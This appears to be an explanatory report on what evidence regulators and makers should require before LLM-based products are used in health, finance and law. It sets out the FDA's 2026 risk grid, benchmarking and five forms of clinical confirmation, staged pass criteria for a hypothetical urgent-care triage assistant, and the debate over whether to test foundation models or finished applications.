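# Evidence required before LLM-based applications are deployed in health, finance and law

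## Models, applications and intended use: what is being tested

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and generates new text in response to a user's input. Companies now sell LLM-based products that give health advice, help lenders or investors make decisions, or draft contracts and court filings. A bad answer in these fields can do serious harm. In health, use is already widespread. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information during the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

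Regulators, companies and professional bodies disagree about what evidence should be required before people rely on LLM-based applications, and about who should provide it. Part of the problem is that "the AI passed the test" can refer to either a foundation model or an application. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as an LLM, that others build products on. An application is the finished product people use: the model plus its instructions, data sources, filters, screen design and place in a workflow.

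The developer trains the foundation model, the application maker builds the product, and the deployer puts the product to use. One company can fill all three roles. In health care, the developer and the application maker are usually separate, according to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, for its outside advisers.

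Suppose a company sells an urgent-care assistant for patients. A patient types in their symptoms, and the assistant advises them to stay home, see a doctor this week or go to the emergency department now. The company did not train the LLM but pays a developer for access to it. A chain of clinics, the deployer, puts the assistant on its website. The patient uses the LLM only through the application.

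### What an application adds to its model

Everything between the LLM and the patient can change the advice, including the prompt, which here means the standing instructions that the developer places before the patient's words. Hua and colleagues gave eleven models short patient accounts and used another model to sort each reply into one of four actions: ask for more information, self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. Their main score, macro-F1, accounts for missed cases and false alarms for each action, then averages the four results on a scale of 0 to 100, so rare actions count as much as common ones. Without instructions, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4. A minimal instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved the scores of ten of the eleven models and raised the range to 46.9–63.4.

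This one-line instruction had a large effect, even though the model's developer may never see it, but many errors remained. When the correct response was to ask the patient for more information, only 33.5% of the replies given with the instruction kept to that. An LLM drafted the cases, and a doctoral student and a medical trainee reviewed the doubtful ones, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures.

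The maker can also supply documents for the model to consult. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, took 566 short intake notes of the kind a telephone nurse writes and asked gpt-5.2 how urgently each caller needed care. Working from only the note and a list of possible answers, the model matched the reference answer in 47% of cases and over-triaged in 44%, meaning it chose more urgent care than the reference did. The researchers then put the same model inside a pipeline that picks the relevant guideline from a set of 314 and has the model answer that guideline's yes-or-no questions. A fixed rule then sets the level of care according to the most urgent question answered "yes". With the pipeline, accuracy rose to 95% and over-triage fell to 2% at most.

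The test suited the pipeline because the guidelines' authors wrote the notes, each to test a single guideline question. It is good evidence that an application can behave very differently from the model it uses, but much weaker evidence that patients would do better.

Retrieval, the technique of fetching documents and adding them to the prompt, can also make a model less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven LLMs with and without retrieval and found that this can happen even when safe models are combined with safe documents. The reason is still unclear. One possible explanation, raised in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), is that the extra text itself disrupts the model's safety training. These studies concern unsafe output in general, not triage, but a maker who adds a library of sound leaflets should not assume that the developer's safety results still apply.

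Filters screen what goes into the model and what comes out. An assistant that refuses every question about chest pain will never give bad advice about it, but it will also fail the patient who needed to be told to call an ambulance. Janiszewski and colleagues seem right to count a case in which their pipeline recommends nothing as under-triage, the error of sending a sick person to less care than they need.

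The interface matters even when the medical advice is sound. Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT. The reply began with advice to sit down and sip water, followed by a long list of reasons to call 911 and then common causes. It ended with the questions that would show which advice applied. A dizzy person reading this on a phone has to work out the next step alone. A developer could use the same model but show one question at a time.

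A design that works for one group of users can also fail another. The ALLMTS pipeline treats any symptom missing from the note as absent, which is reasonable when a nurse has taken the history. But a patient with a weak arm may type only that they are dizzy, and the pipeline would then record no weakness. Patients also word things in their own way. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), changes to gender and writing style affected LLMs' treatment recommendations more than those of human annotators. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that surface changes in how a patient presents can shift a model's advice, and that the danger depends heavily on the model and the change. Several of the models in that study are small and much less capable than the best now on sale, so the size of the problem in a current product needs to be measured anew.

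### Intended use and the duties that follow from it

Intended use is the purpose, users and setting for which a maker offers a product. EU law, including the AI Act, uses the term "intended purpose". The US definition, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, rests on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Advertising, product design and the circumstances of sale can each show that intent. A company that advertises its assistant as a way to find out whether you need the emergency department would struggle to deny that this is the intended use. But a maker's knowledge that doctors use an authorised device for something else does not by itself create a new intended use.

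Regulators base duties on intended use because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. FDA staff point out that one foundation model could power both a tool that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. An educational tool for training doctors is probably not a medical device. Software that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendation for their own case is a device, and the FDA intends to focus on such software. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and requires more of makers as the risk rises.

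Evaluators also need a named task and population to choose test cases and decide what error rate is tolerable. Intended use determines who is responsible for the result, too. The maker of the urgent-care assistant makes the medical claim, so it must support that claim, even though someone else trained the LLM. The FDA already applies this rule to other off-the-shelf software. A device manufacturer that uses such software gives up control over its development but remains responsible for the device's performance.

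Most AI devices reached the US market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device in intended use, technology and performance, a route described in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. LLM products fit this route awkwardly, and sources disagree on whether any has been cleared through it. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, counts one, cleared in December 2025 for the company UpDoc. That product wraps LLM conversation around a fixed clinical protocol. The two sources may define "generative" differently. The FDA's 2024 briefing calls a device generative only if generative methods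 are integral to its output or functionality.

### Why open-ended conversation strains the idea

Intended use was a workable basis for testing when software had bounded inputs and outputs. FDA staff describe an app that tells a user whether the literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug they enter. If the app covered 200 herbs and 1,000 drugs, its maker could test all 200,000 pairs, and each pair would give the same answer every time.

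If an LLM runs behind the same interface without good controls, the app may suggest a different herb and drug to take, which makes it a treatment adviser. It may also report an interaction that does not exist. Similarly, a tool for summarising consultations can become a diagnostic tool by adding a diagnosis that the doctor never raised. In each case, the product has gone beyond its maker's stated purpose, which has not changed.

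Open-ended input is one reason testing is difficult. In its August 2026 discussion paper, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the FDA conceded that the possible inputs and outputs of a generative product are far too varied for its maker to cover with the extensive testing that suited earlier software. Testers can only sample them, and a sample is informative only if it resembles what patients will type.

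Output also varies because LLM products commonly pick each word with a degree of randomness, so the same complaint can draw different advice at different times. The FDA's 2024 glossary defines a "locked" model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input. An LLM with random sampling does not meet that definition, even if its developer never alters it. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence, and testers have to repeat each case and count how often the model gets it right. When Janiszewski and colleagues repeated their runs, they found that the unaided model's errors were systematic, so randomness is not always the main cause.

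Conversation over several turns is probably the hardest part to test. Hua and colleagues built their cases so that patients disclose information in up to three steps, because the right advice changes along the way. If a dizzy patient adds that one side of the body is weak, they need emergency care at once. If they add that they skipped lunch and soon felt better, and there are no warning signs, self-care may be enough. This design is still simpler than a live exchange, because the models saw the patient's statements so far but no earlier replies of their own. In a live exchange, the assistant's questions affect what the patient reveals next, and a poor early question can keep the patient from ever mentioning the decisive symptom.

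### Three things evidence can show

Some evidence shows that a model can do a task. For example, an LLM that picks the right level of care for a set of written cases can do so at least for cases like those. This evidence is the cheapest to collect and can be reused for many applications, but it doesn't cover whatever an application's maker adds to the model afterwards.

Evidence of reliability concerns whether the application, as configured, does its task consistently for its intended users. Hua and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT Health, a finished consumer product, which under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the non-urgent cases suited to home care. Those figures are better evidence of what a user would encounter than a score for the underlying model could be. Still, clinicians wrote the cases, and they describe symptoms better than most patients do.

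Testing whether people are better off is a further step that requires comparing the assistant with what they would otherwise have. Patients may ignore correct advice or be unable to get a follow-up appointment. A mediocre assistant could help someone who would otherwise get no advice, while a fairly accurate one could do harm if the clinic chain used it to replace nurses who did better. Studies of whether people benefit usually measure intermediate outcomes rather than health itself. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which patients gave their history to an LLM before seeing a specialist; consultations became more efficient and patients felt their care was better coordinated. Those are benefits, but deploying an urgent-care assistant would also require evidence that fewer people come to harm.

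### Four positions and five disputed questions

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, and the advice in them varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Most of the disagreement across health, finance and law is between four positions.

Supporters of staged testing want the maker to test the finished application for its intended use, and to expose real people to it only as it passes each stage. The FDA's discussion paper similarly suggests evaluating the product as configured for real-world use.

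Others would test general competence, as licensing boards do with doctors, because nobody can run a separate trial for every use of a general-purpose system. Eglovitch reports that the FDA cites two studies that propose licensing examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation for such systems.

Advocates of early release would accept less evidence beforehand and monitor the product closely once it is in use. Innolitics, which has clients who would save money this way, argues that a premarket study covers only one model version and one test population, whereas monitoring catches failures that could not have been predicted from earlier studies.

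The last position leaves the judgement to the firm or professional who uses the tool and already answers for the work. It fits most naturally in finance and law. In health, providers resist it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance.

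Which of these is most persuasive depends largely on five questions:

- Do model scores predict how an application performs with its users? If they do, much of the testing of individual products is duplication.
- Can a general-purpose model be held to an intended use? Staged testing for one use loses much of its point if the product keeps wandering into others.
- Do supervising professionals catch the errors? The case for relying on firms and professionals needs them to.
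- How much can testing before release detect, and at what cost? Rare harms may escape any trial that a maker could afford, and delay also has victims if the product works.
- Does the evidence still hold after the model changes? The developer may update the LLM behind the urgent-care assistant when neither the maker nor the clinics asked for it.

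## The case for testing the finished application in stages

Supporters of staged testing argue that harm occurs when someone acts on a model's answer. If the urgent-care assistant tells a dizzy patient to rest without asking about weakness on one side of the body, a stroke patient may miss the hours in which treatment works. Testing the model alone would not show whether the product asks about this weakness, so supporters would test the product as configured.

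Some faults appear only when real people use a product, and testing in stages limits how many people those faults reach. A fault that affects one patient in 200 would appear about five times in a supervised study of 1,000 patients, with a nurse there to catch it, but would reach about 5,000 people after a launch to a million. The maker should therefore begin with tests that put nobody at risk, move on to a few closely watched patients, and open the product to everyone only if those stages go well.

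*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a case that shows why good early results are not enough. An AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, performed as well as specialists in a large study of past images but then failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. The system was not an LLM, but its problems came from outside the model, so testing the model alone could not have revealed them.

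*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, notes that people often cite studies with very different designs as if they supported the same claims about deployment. Staged testing guards against this because passing one stage justifies only moving to the next.

### The comparison with drug trials

Medical researchers already test drugs in stages. After laboratory and animal work, they run a phase 1 trial in a small group to look for a safe dose. In phase 2 they look for early signs of benefit and for side effects, and in phase 3 they compare the drug with standard care in a large trial. Phase 4 is surveillance after the drug goes on sale.

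Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, matched these phases to AI products. In phase 0, developers research users' needs, build the algorithm and score it. In phase 1, they choose the balance between missed cases and false alarms, the equivalent of finding a dose, and watch people work through invented scenarios. In phase 2, intended users try the product in a medical setting. Phase 3 tests whether patients do better, and phase 4 checks for declining performance. All the authors worked for IBM, which sold health AI at the time, yet they advised that developers ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases.

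*Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes in detail a four-phase framework for hospitals published by You et al. (2025). In phase 1, the hospital runs the tool on old records, or on live ones with the output hidden from clinicians and patients. For example, an LLM might read past notes to find patients who qualify for a clinical trial. In phase 2, the hospital connects the tool to live data, but most staff still cannot see its results. The team decides which nurse, doctor or pharmacist would act on an output, and sets thresholds for later monitoring.

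In phase 3, several clinics use the tool and the hospital compares it with current care. Stanford and Mass General Brigham, two large US hospital systems, piloted software that turns a consultation into a draft note. They compared the drafts with notes written by clinicians and also measured clinicians' burnout. In phase 4, the hospital monitors the tool and can withdraw it if it doesn't work. The framework also covers tools that are not medical devices. This matters in the US because hospitals there can deploy AI models they built themselves without FDA certification, as Anbil and Khot note.

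Phase numbers mean different things in these two schemes. Clinicians use the product in phase 2 of Park and colleagues' scheme, but mostly cannot see its output in phase 2 of the hospital scheme. Buyers therefore learn little when a vendor advertises an AI product as "phase 2".

LLM applications also differ from drugs because their advice works only through somebody's decision, whereas a drug acts on the body whether or not the patient understands it. The same output can help one user and mislead another, so testers cannot assess the product apart from its users. For a tool that assists doctors, Park and colleagues would compare doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't, rather than comparing the tool alone with doctors.

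A drug also remains the same molecule, whereas software and its surroundings change. Park and colleagues compare the change in surroundings to bacteria growing resistant to an antibiotic. A product that keeps learning may need to repeat several phases of testing at once. A drug company can hire a contractor to run a trial separately from the clinic, but an AI tool has to run within the clinic's own records and routines.

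The early stages of testing can be quicker and cheaper for software than for a drug, because a developer can run thousands of old cases through the software overnight without trying it on patients.

The order of the work and the rule that a product must pass one stage before it enters the next both carry over. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, adds the principle that the evidence should be stronger the closer an output comes to an irreversible act.

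### The FDA's discussion paper and its risk grid

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is the most detailed official outline of staged testing for LLM products. The agency issued it on 18 August 2026 as a request for comments, not as guidance or policy. The FDA states that the paper does not propose policy changes or set out the evidence the agency expects in future applications, so a company that followed every idea in it would still have no assurance of authorisation. The paper also does not address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what it discusses.

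Formal FDA guidance on generative AI devices may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, recalls that for AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. Meanwhile, a lawyer told MedTech Dive that many companies are keeping to uses that don't trigger device regulation, because nobody wants to go first.

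The FDA's starting point is a grid for judging the risk of each function in a product. One axis is how independently the function acts, in four levels:

- It gives information without pointing to an action.
- It directs the user towards an action.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
- It takes action alone.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid with the usual method for assessing device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. With less human oversight, a wrong output is more likely to do harm.

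In the paper's examples, a score for a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke is non-directive information, while urging a patient to seek emergency care directs action. According to Innolitics, the FDA places advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid. It places advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain high on the grid, along with advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting insulin that many people with diabetes take. A mistake in either of these last two kinds of advice could kill the patient.

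Functions that act alone also differ in how much harm their errors can do. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. There is usually time to correct a poor choice of antibiotic, but there may not be if a clot-dissolving drug is given to someone who is bleeding into the brain.

Makers could not lower their product's risk level just by rewording its output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. An output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference.

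An application's risk may also depend on who uses it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. The agency raises a similar question about generalist doctors who use a tool in a specialist's field. It is also considering conversations that begin with general information and become more directive.

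The urgent-care assistant only gives advice, but it would count as action-directing and sit near the severe end because that advice sends people home or to hospital. The FDA would count errors in both directions, since needless emergency visits also use up resources, frighten patients and reduce trust.

The grid is unfinished. Covington points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each region would require or how the regions relate to the three existing device classes. The paper also does not settle which functions count as devices. For now, a maker can use the grid to rank its products by risk but not to work out what to submit.

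### Benchmarking the finished product

Before a product goes on sale, the FDA would have its maker benchmark it and then carry out clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means running many cases through the product as configured for use, without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements from the paper, and a maker would choose among them according to the product's intended use and risk. The last column below applies each element to the urgent-care assistant.

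| Element | What testers look for | Example for the urgent-care assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Speed of escalation, false reassurance, too much or too little escalation | A patient mentions a heavy arm in the third message, and the advice changes at once |
| Staying in scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift; needless refusal also fails | A patient pleads for a sedative dose |
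| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | The assistant admits that it cannot judge a rash from a description |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | A severe headache during pregnancy gets different advice |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, settling on a cause too early | The assistant asks about weakness before it blames a missed lunch |
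| Working with numbers | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | It reads a temperature of 102 as Fahrenheit |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user, overreliance | The instruction to go to hospital comes first |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, order of information, long conversations | The advice stays the same when symptoms come in a different order |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | The assistant misses no more emergencies among people who write in dialect |
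| Agentic conduct | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | This applies only if the assistant can act, for example by booking appointments |

The maker would fix the test methods, scoring rules and acceptance criteria in advance. Judges, including LLM judges, should be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. Arnold & Porter add that the FDA may let qualified outside organisations run parts of the testing or maintain the datasets.

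Public benchmarks are a weak basis for this work, and the FDA acknowledges the reasons. The model may have seen the answers in training (contamination). Scores may be so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish good products from better ones. The test cases may also poorly represent the product's real users.

Testers also need something to compare the score with. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possibilities from the paper: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. The panel is probably the harder standard, because its members can correct one another's mistakes. The FDA suggests that if a clinician will work with the product, the fair comparison may involve the two working together.

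### Five forms of clinical confirmation

A benchmark may miss problems that come from users, clinical routines or the mix of patients. The FDA therefore describes five ways to test a product under real or realistic conditions. Lenz notes that all five have precedents with other devices, and that benchmarking and confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. The agency is still asking how makers should choose among the five methods, so the case for skipping one has to rest on what that method can detect.

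In a retrospective evaluation, makers run past patients' inputs through the product and compare its answers with what clinicians did or what happened later. This is inexpensive and shows how the product handles the way patients actually write. When records are scarce, the FDA would allow makers to add synthetic cases. The method cannot show what a patient would have done with the answer. Skipping it makes sense when no past records resemble what the product will receive, as may happen with a new kind of chatbot.

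Replaying records works especially badly for conversation. In a transcript, a nurse might ask a dizzy patient when she last ate, and the patient might reply that she skipped lunch. If the assistant being tested asks instead whether one arm feels weak, the record contains no answer. The tester could feed in the reply about lunch, which would make no sense, or stop and score only the first turn. Another LLM could play the patient and invent an answer, but then the test is a simulation. Replay is therefore useful for a patient's opening message but becomes less informative with each later turn.

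Shadow deployment runs the product on live cases while hiding its output from the people making the decisions. It can reveal missing data, slow connections and kinds of patient nobody planned for. A shadow run in the Thai clinics would probably have exposed the problem of rejected images before nurses depended on the system. Shadow deployment is a strong test of accuracy for software that reads a scan and gives one answer, but it can't show whether doctors would trust that answer too much.

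When a chatbot runs silently beside a nurse's online chat, the patient sees and answers only the nurse's questions. The tester learns what the chatbot would have written next at each point in the conversation, without learning how the patient would have replied. The test could reveal that the chatbot fails to react to an obvious emergency, but not whether its questions would have uncovered a hidden one.

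In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when shadow testing would give reliable enough evidence. A chatbot maker could reasonably use shadow testing only to check technical connections, or skip it if the product has none.

Standardised patients are people trained to act out a medical case consistently. They talk with the product live, so testers can see which questions it asks and whether its advice drifts over a long exchange. An actor can play a rare emergency 50 times and reveal the decisive symptom only when asked. But actors are not frightened or in pain, and the scriptwriter has already decided which details matter. They also don't have to act on the advice, so testers learn little about whether patients would follow it. A tool that never converses with patients, such as one that summarises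 records, doesn't need to be tested with actors.

In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the product handled real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or a machine gave the answer. This suits questions with several acceptable answers, such as how soon to arrange a follow-up. However, clinicians can judge only what they see, so a transcript may look excellent even if the assistant never asked about a patient's weak arm. The maker may not need a panel of clinicians when a later diagnosis or laboratory result settles the question.

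A prospective study enrols patients and follows what happens as they or their clinicians use the product. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the product at random. This is the only one of the five that can show whether people act on the advice and fare better than they would have without it. But it covers a limited number of places and one period in the product's life, and it may miss rare harms. Measures that stand in for health can also mislead. According to the gallbladder review, better recognition of anatomy by surgical AI does not prove that surgeons injure fewer patients.

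The FDA says some products might not need a prospective study. A developer has a good case for skipping one when a wrong answer would do little harm, or when a clinician can easily check every output against its source. The maker of the urgent-care assistant would probably struggle to justify skipping it, because patients would act on the advice at once, without a clinician reviewing it first.

The five forms do not have to be used in the FDA's order. Innolitics describes each as more rigorous than the last and as exposing patients more, but testing with actors puts no patient at risk, so a maker could do it before using any live data.

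### Setting the pass mark in advance

The maker should write down a rule for passing each stage before seeing any results. Otherwise, a team that likes its product can find reasons to call the result good enough.

*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* (King, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot that King's team built to direct tobacco users in Utah to a telephone service that helps people quit. The chatbot was available in English and Spanish and used GPT-4o, a model now well behind the best. Early results impressed the team, but the project's leaders wanted a concrete benchmark before they would include the chatbot.

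A different LLM wrote 100 questions about giving up tobacco and 50 on unrelated subjects. Three experts independently read each of the chatbot's answers and marked it as a problem if, for instance, it invented facts, recommended a medicine by name or gave advice on quitting without mentioning the approved services. The chatbot passed if no more than 5% of its answers drew objections from two or more experts. The experts also had to reach at least 0.80 on a statistical measure of agreement. Any one expert could send a seriously unsafe answer for wider review.

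The English version passed, with two or more experts objecting to three of the 100 answers to relevant questions and two of the 50 answers to off-topic ones. In Spanish, the experts accepted only 68 of the 100 answers to relevant questions, and the team stopped without running the off-topic questions. Only some of the documents the chatbot consulted were fully in Spanish, and another LLM had translated the test questions from English.

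The agreement score in Spanish was only 0.45, so the experts partly disagreed about what counted as a problem, and the figure of 68 is rough. The result is still good evidence for testing the finished product, because both versions ran on GPT-4o and a score for the model alone would not have distinguished them.

King recommends using new questions after a failed round so that developers don't tune the chatbot to the old ones. The numbers are practical starting points rather than scientifically derived limits, and 100 questions are too few to show that the true error rate is below 5%. King cautions that the method may not be enough for clinical settings, where the urgent-care assistant would operate.

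### The urgent-care assistant, stage by stage

The plan below shows what written rules for the assistant could look like, using illustrative numbers. The product moves on if it meets the pass criterion at the end of a stage. A stopping rule interrupts the stage before then.

| Stage | Pass criterion | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking: 500 written cases, five runs each | The assistant sends at least 97% of emergencies to emergency care, and at most 10% of home-care cases | It tells a patient with clear signs of a stroke or heart attack to stay home |
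| Retrospective evaluation: 2,000 opening messages from past patients | For 98% of patients who had an emergency, the first reply escalates or asks about a warning sign | It repeatedly reassures patients from one age or language group who had an emergency |
| Shadow deployment: two weeks beside the clinics' nurse chat | 99% of replies arrive within ten seconds, and no message goes missing | Hidden output reaches a patient or nurse |
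| Standardised patients: 300 conversations with actors | The assistant finds the decisive symptom at least as often as the clinics' median triage nurse | It strays into prescribing in two conversations |
| Clinician adjudication: 500 patients at one clinic, with a nurse approving all advice | Independent clinicians, unaware of the source, accept the assistant's advice at least as often as nurses' advice | One missed emergency pauses the stage for review, and a second ends it |
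| Prospective study: some clinics, chosen at random, offer the assistant | Delays in emergency care are no more common than at the other clinics, within a margin fixed beforehand | Delayed emergencies cross a limit fixed beforehand, as judged by an independent board |

Limits on both kinds of error are essential. An assistant that sent everyone to hospital would pass any test that counted only missed emergencies.

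It also helps to convert the percentages into numbers of patients. Suppose 100,000 patients use the assistant in a year and 2% of them have an emergency. An assistant that only just met the 97% criterion would miss 60 of those 2,000 emergencies. If another 60,000 patients needed only home care, the 10% limit would allow 6,000 needless trips to hospital. Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on how well the clinics' existing nurse line performs, so the maker should measure that first.

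Lenz criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how to write design requirements for a product whose output varies. A device's acceptance criteria normally come from these requirements. Lenz argues that the paper should address this question before any discussion of risk or testing methods. The criticism is fair, since a company could complete all five forms of confirmation and pass by setting easy targets.

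### Schemes that cover other sectors

Staged testing also applies in finance and law, although the methods need adjusting. For example, a bank can run old loan applications through a credit assistant, but it knows only whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans. The test therefore can't show whether the assistant would have been right to accept applicants the bank turned down.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a research programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which develops ways to measure risk and isn't tied to one sector. ARIA has three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether a system can do what its maker claims. In red teaming, people try to provoke failures, and in field testing, people use the system under ordinary conditions. ARIA does not approve products, and companies do not have to pass its levels before a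 launch.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in 2025, paired organisations that deploy generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. One product in a later sandbox that continued this work uses an LLM to match people with job listings and explain the match. A separate system, which the testers did not assess, decides which candidates count as validated. Testers of an application therefore still have to decide which parts it includes, and a pass for one part could hide a fault in another that affects the same user.

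### Whether low-risk tools would face too much testing

A common objection is that staged testing would subject harmless tools to requirements meant for dangerous ones. The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, supports judging risk by how independently a function operates and the consequences of its errors. But it argues that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on the FDA's grid. If a small difference in description led to much heavier requirements, companies would design products to avoid those requirements rather than to reduce risk. The Chamber also opposes treating products as riskier simply because patients use them. A tool that gathers information for a future appointment is very different from one that tells a patient to change their medication today.

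Supporters of staged testing reply that riskier applications should require more evidence. The maker of a tool that advises on cream for poison ivy might only benchmark a few of the ten elements, test the tool on several hundred past questions and have a pharmacist review the answers. A tool that advises on insulin would need much more evidence, probably including a prospective study. Makers might also share some of the work, since the FDA is considering master files, in which a model's developer could submit information once that the makers of many products could cite.

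This answers the charge of over-testing in principle, but in practice it depends on the FDA specifying what each level of risk requires, which it has not done. The Chamber is right to want worked examples and gradual steps, and the FDA's view of directiveness as a continuum supports this. The Chamber's argument about patients is sound when a clinician will review the output before anyone acts on it, but it gives little reassurance about the urgent-care assistant.

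Testers should also check that a product deserves its low-risk label. If the poison ivy tool will answer a question about chest pain, it belongs much higher on the grid. Even the lightest set of tests should therefore include an attempt to get the product to answer questions outside its scope.

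## The case for testing general competence instead of each use

Nobody can test an LLM on every subject a user might raise, so some experts would judge its general competence instead. One proposal is to test the foundation model, because thousands of products may share it. Another is for a public body to license AI systems much as states license doctors, with a broad exam followed by supervised work.

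### One test for thousands of products

Suppose 1,000 companies build health products on one LLM. If each company separately tests whether the model correctly identifies ibuprofen as risky late in pregnancy, they do the same work 1,000 times, and some will do it badly. The developer or an independent laboratory could run the test once, with far more cases than a small company could afford to write.

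Only the model's developer can repair some faults. If the urgent-care assistant gives poor advice about overdoses, its maker can rewrite the prompt or add a filter but usually can't retrain the model. Hall Render notes that application makers can lack information about a model's training, evaluation and updates, so the maker may not find the cause. When the developer corrects a fault, every product that moves to the new version can benefit.

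Supporters can also point to the cost of testing each product. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, a law firm's study of the market, argues that FDA oversight throughout a product's life is raising barriers to entry and concentrating the market for health AI. A start-up that could cite the model developer's test results would need less money to compete, but it would also depend more on the few developers able to pay for such tests.

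A shared exam would be a smaller change that still saves some of this money. Innolitics welcomes the FDA's interest in common benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare scores across products. Each maker would avoid the cost of writing questions but would still have to test its own finished product, rather than rely on another product's score. The ALLMTS experiment supports this limit, since the same model was far more accurate inside the pipeline than alone.

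It is also hard to say what a foundation model should be good at. AI Now Institute's *10 key insights from a rapid expert deliberation* (2024), a summary of a discussion about an "FDA for AI", reports no consensus on what counts as efficacy. Regulators can ask whether a drug works against a given disease, but a foundation model has no single purpose. It is easier to look for dangers that everyone recognises than to show that a model is good enough, which may partly explain what model-level testing covers today.

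### What model-level testing covers now

When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the model's results on tests of ability and risk. Some cards cover health. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5, for example, gave results on HealthBench, a test that scores a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by doctors. But much of a typical card concerns catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and whether the model deceives people.

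The cards often omit what an application maker would need to know before relying on them. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), developers tend to disclose their evaluations but give limited information about methods, outside involvement and overlap between training and test data, so contamination is hard to rule out. Developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall may partly reflect new indicators and newly added companies, so it does not show that every developer became more secretive.

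Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test leading models, sometimes before release. They concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, so a hospital or bank can learn very little from their results about ordinary professional mistakes.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. Most must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke failures, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

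The voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act, signed by many leading developers, lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, including risks to public health. A model that gave millions of people the same dangerous medical advice might therefore count as a systemic risk, but an occasional wrong answer about a headache or a loan would not. The Act covers emergency triage and credit scoring separately, as high-risk uses of a finished system. EU lawmakers therefore regulated both the model and the application, and did not let a test of one replace a test of the other.

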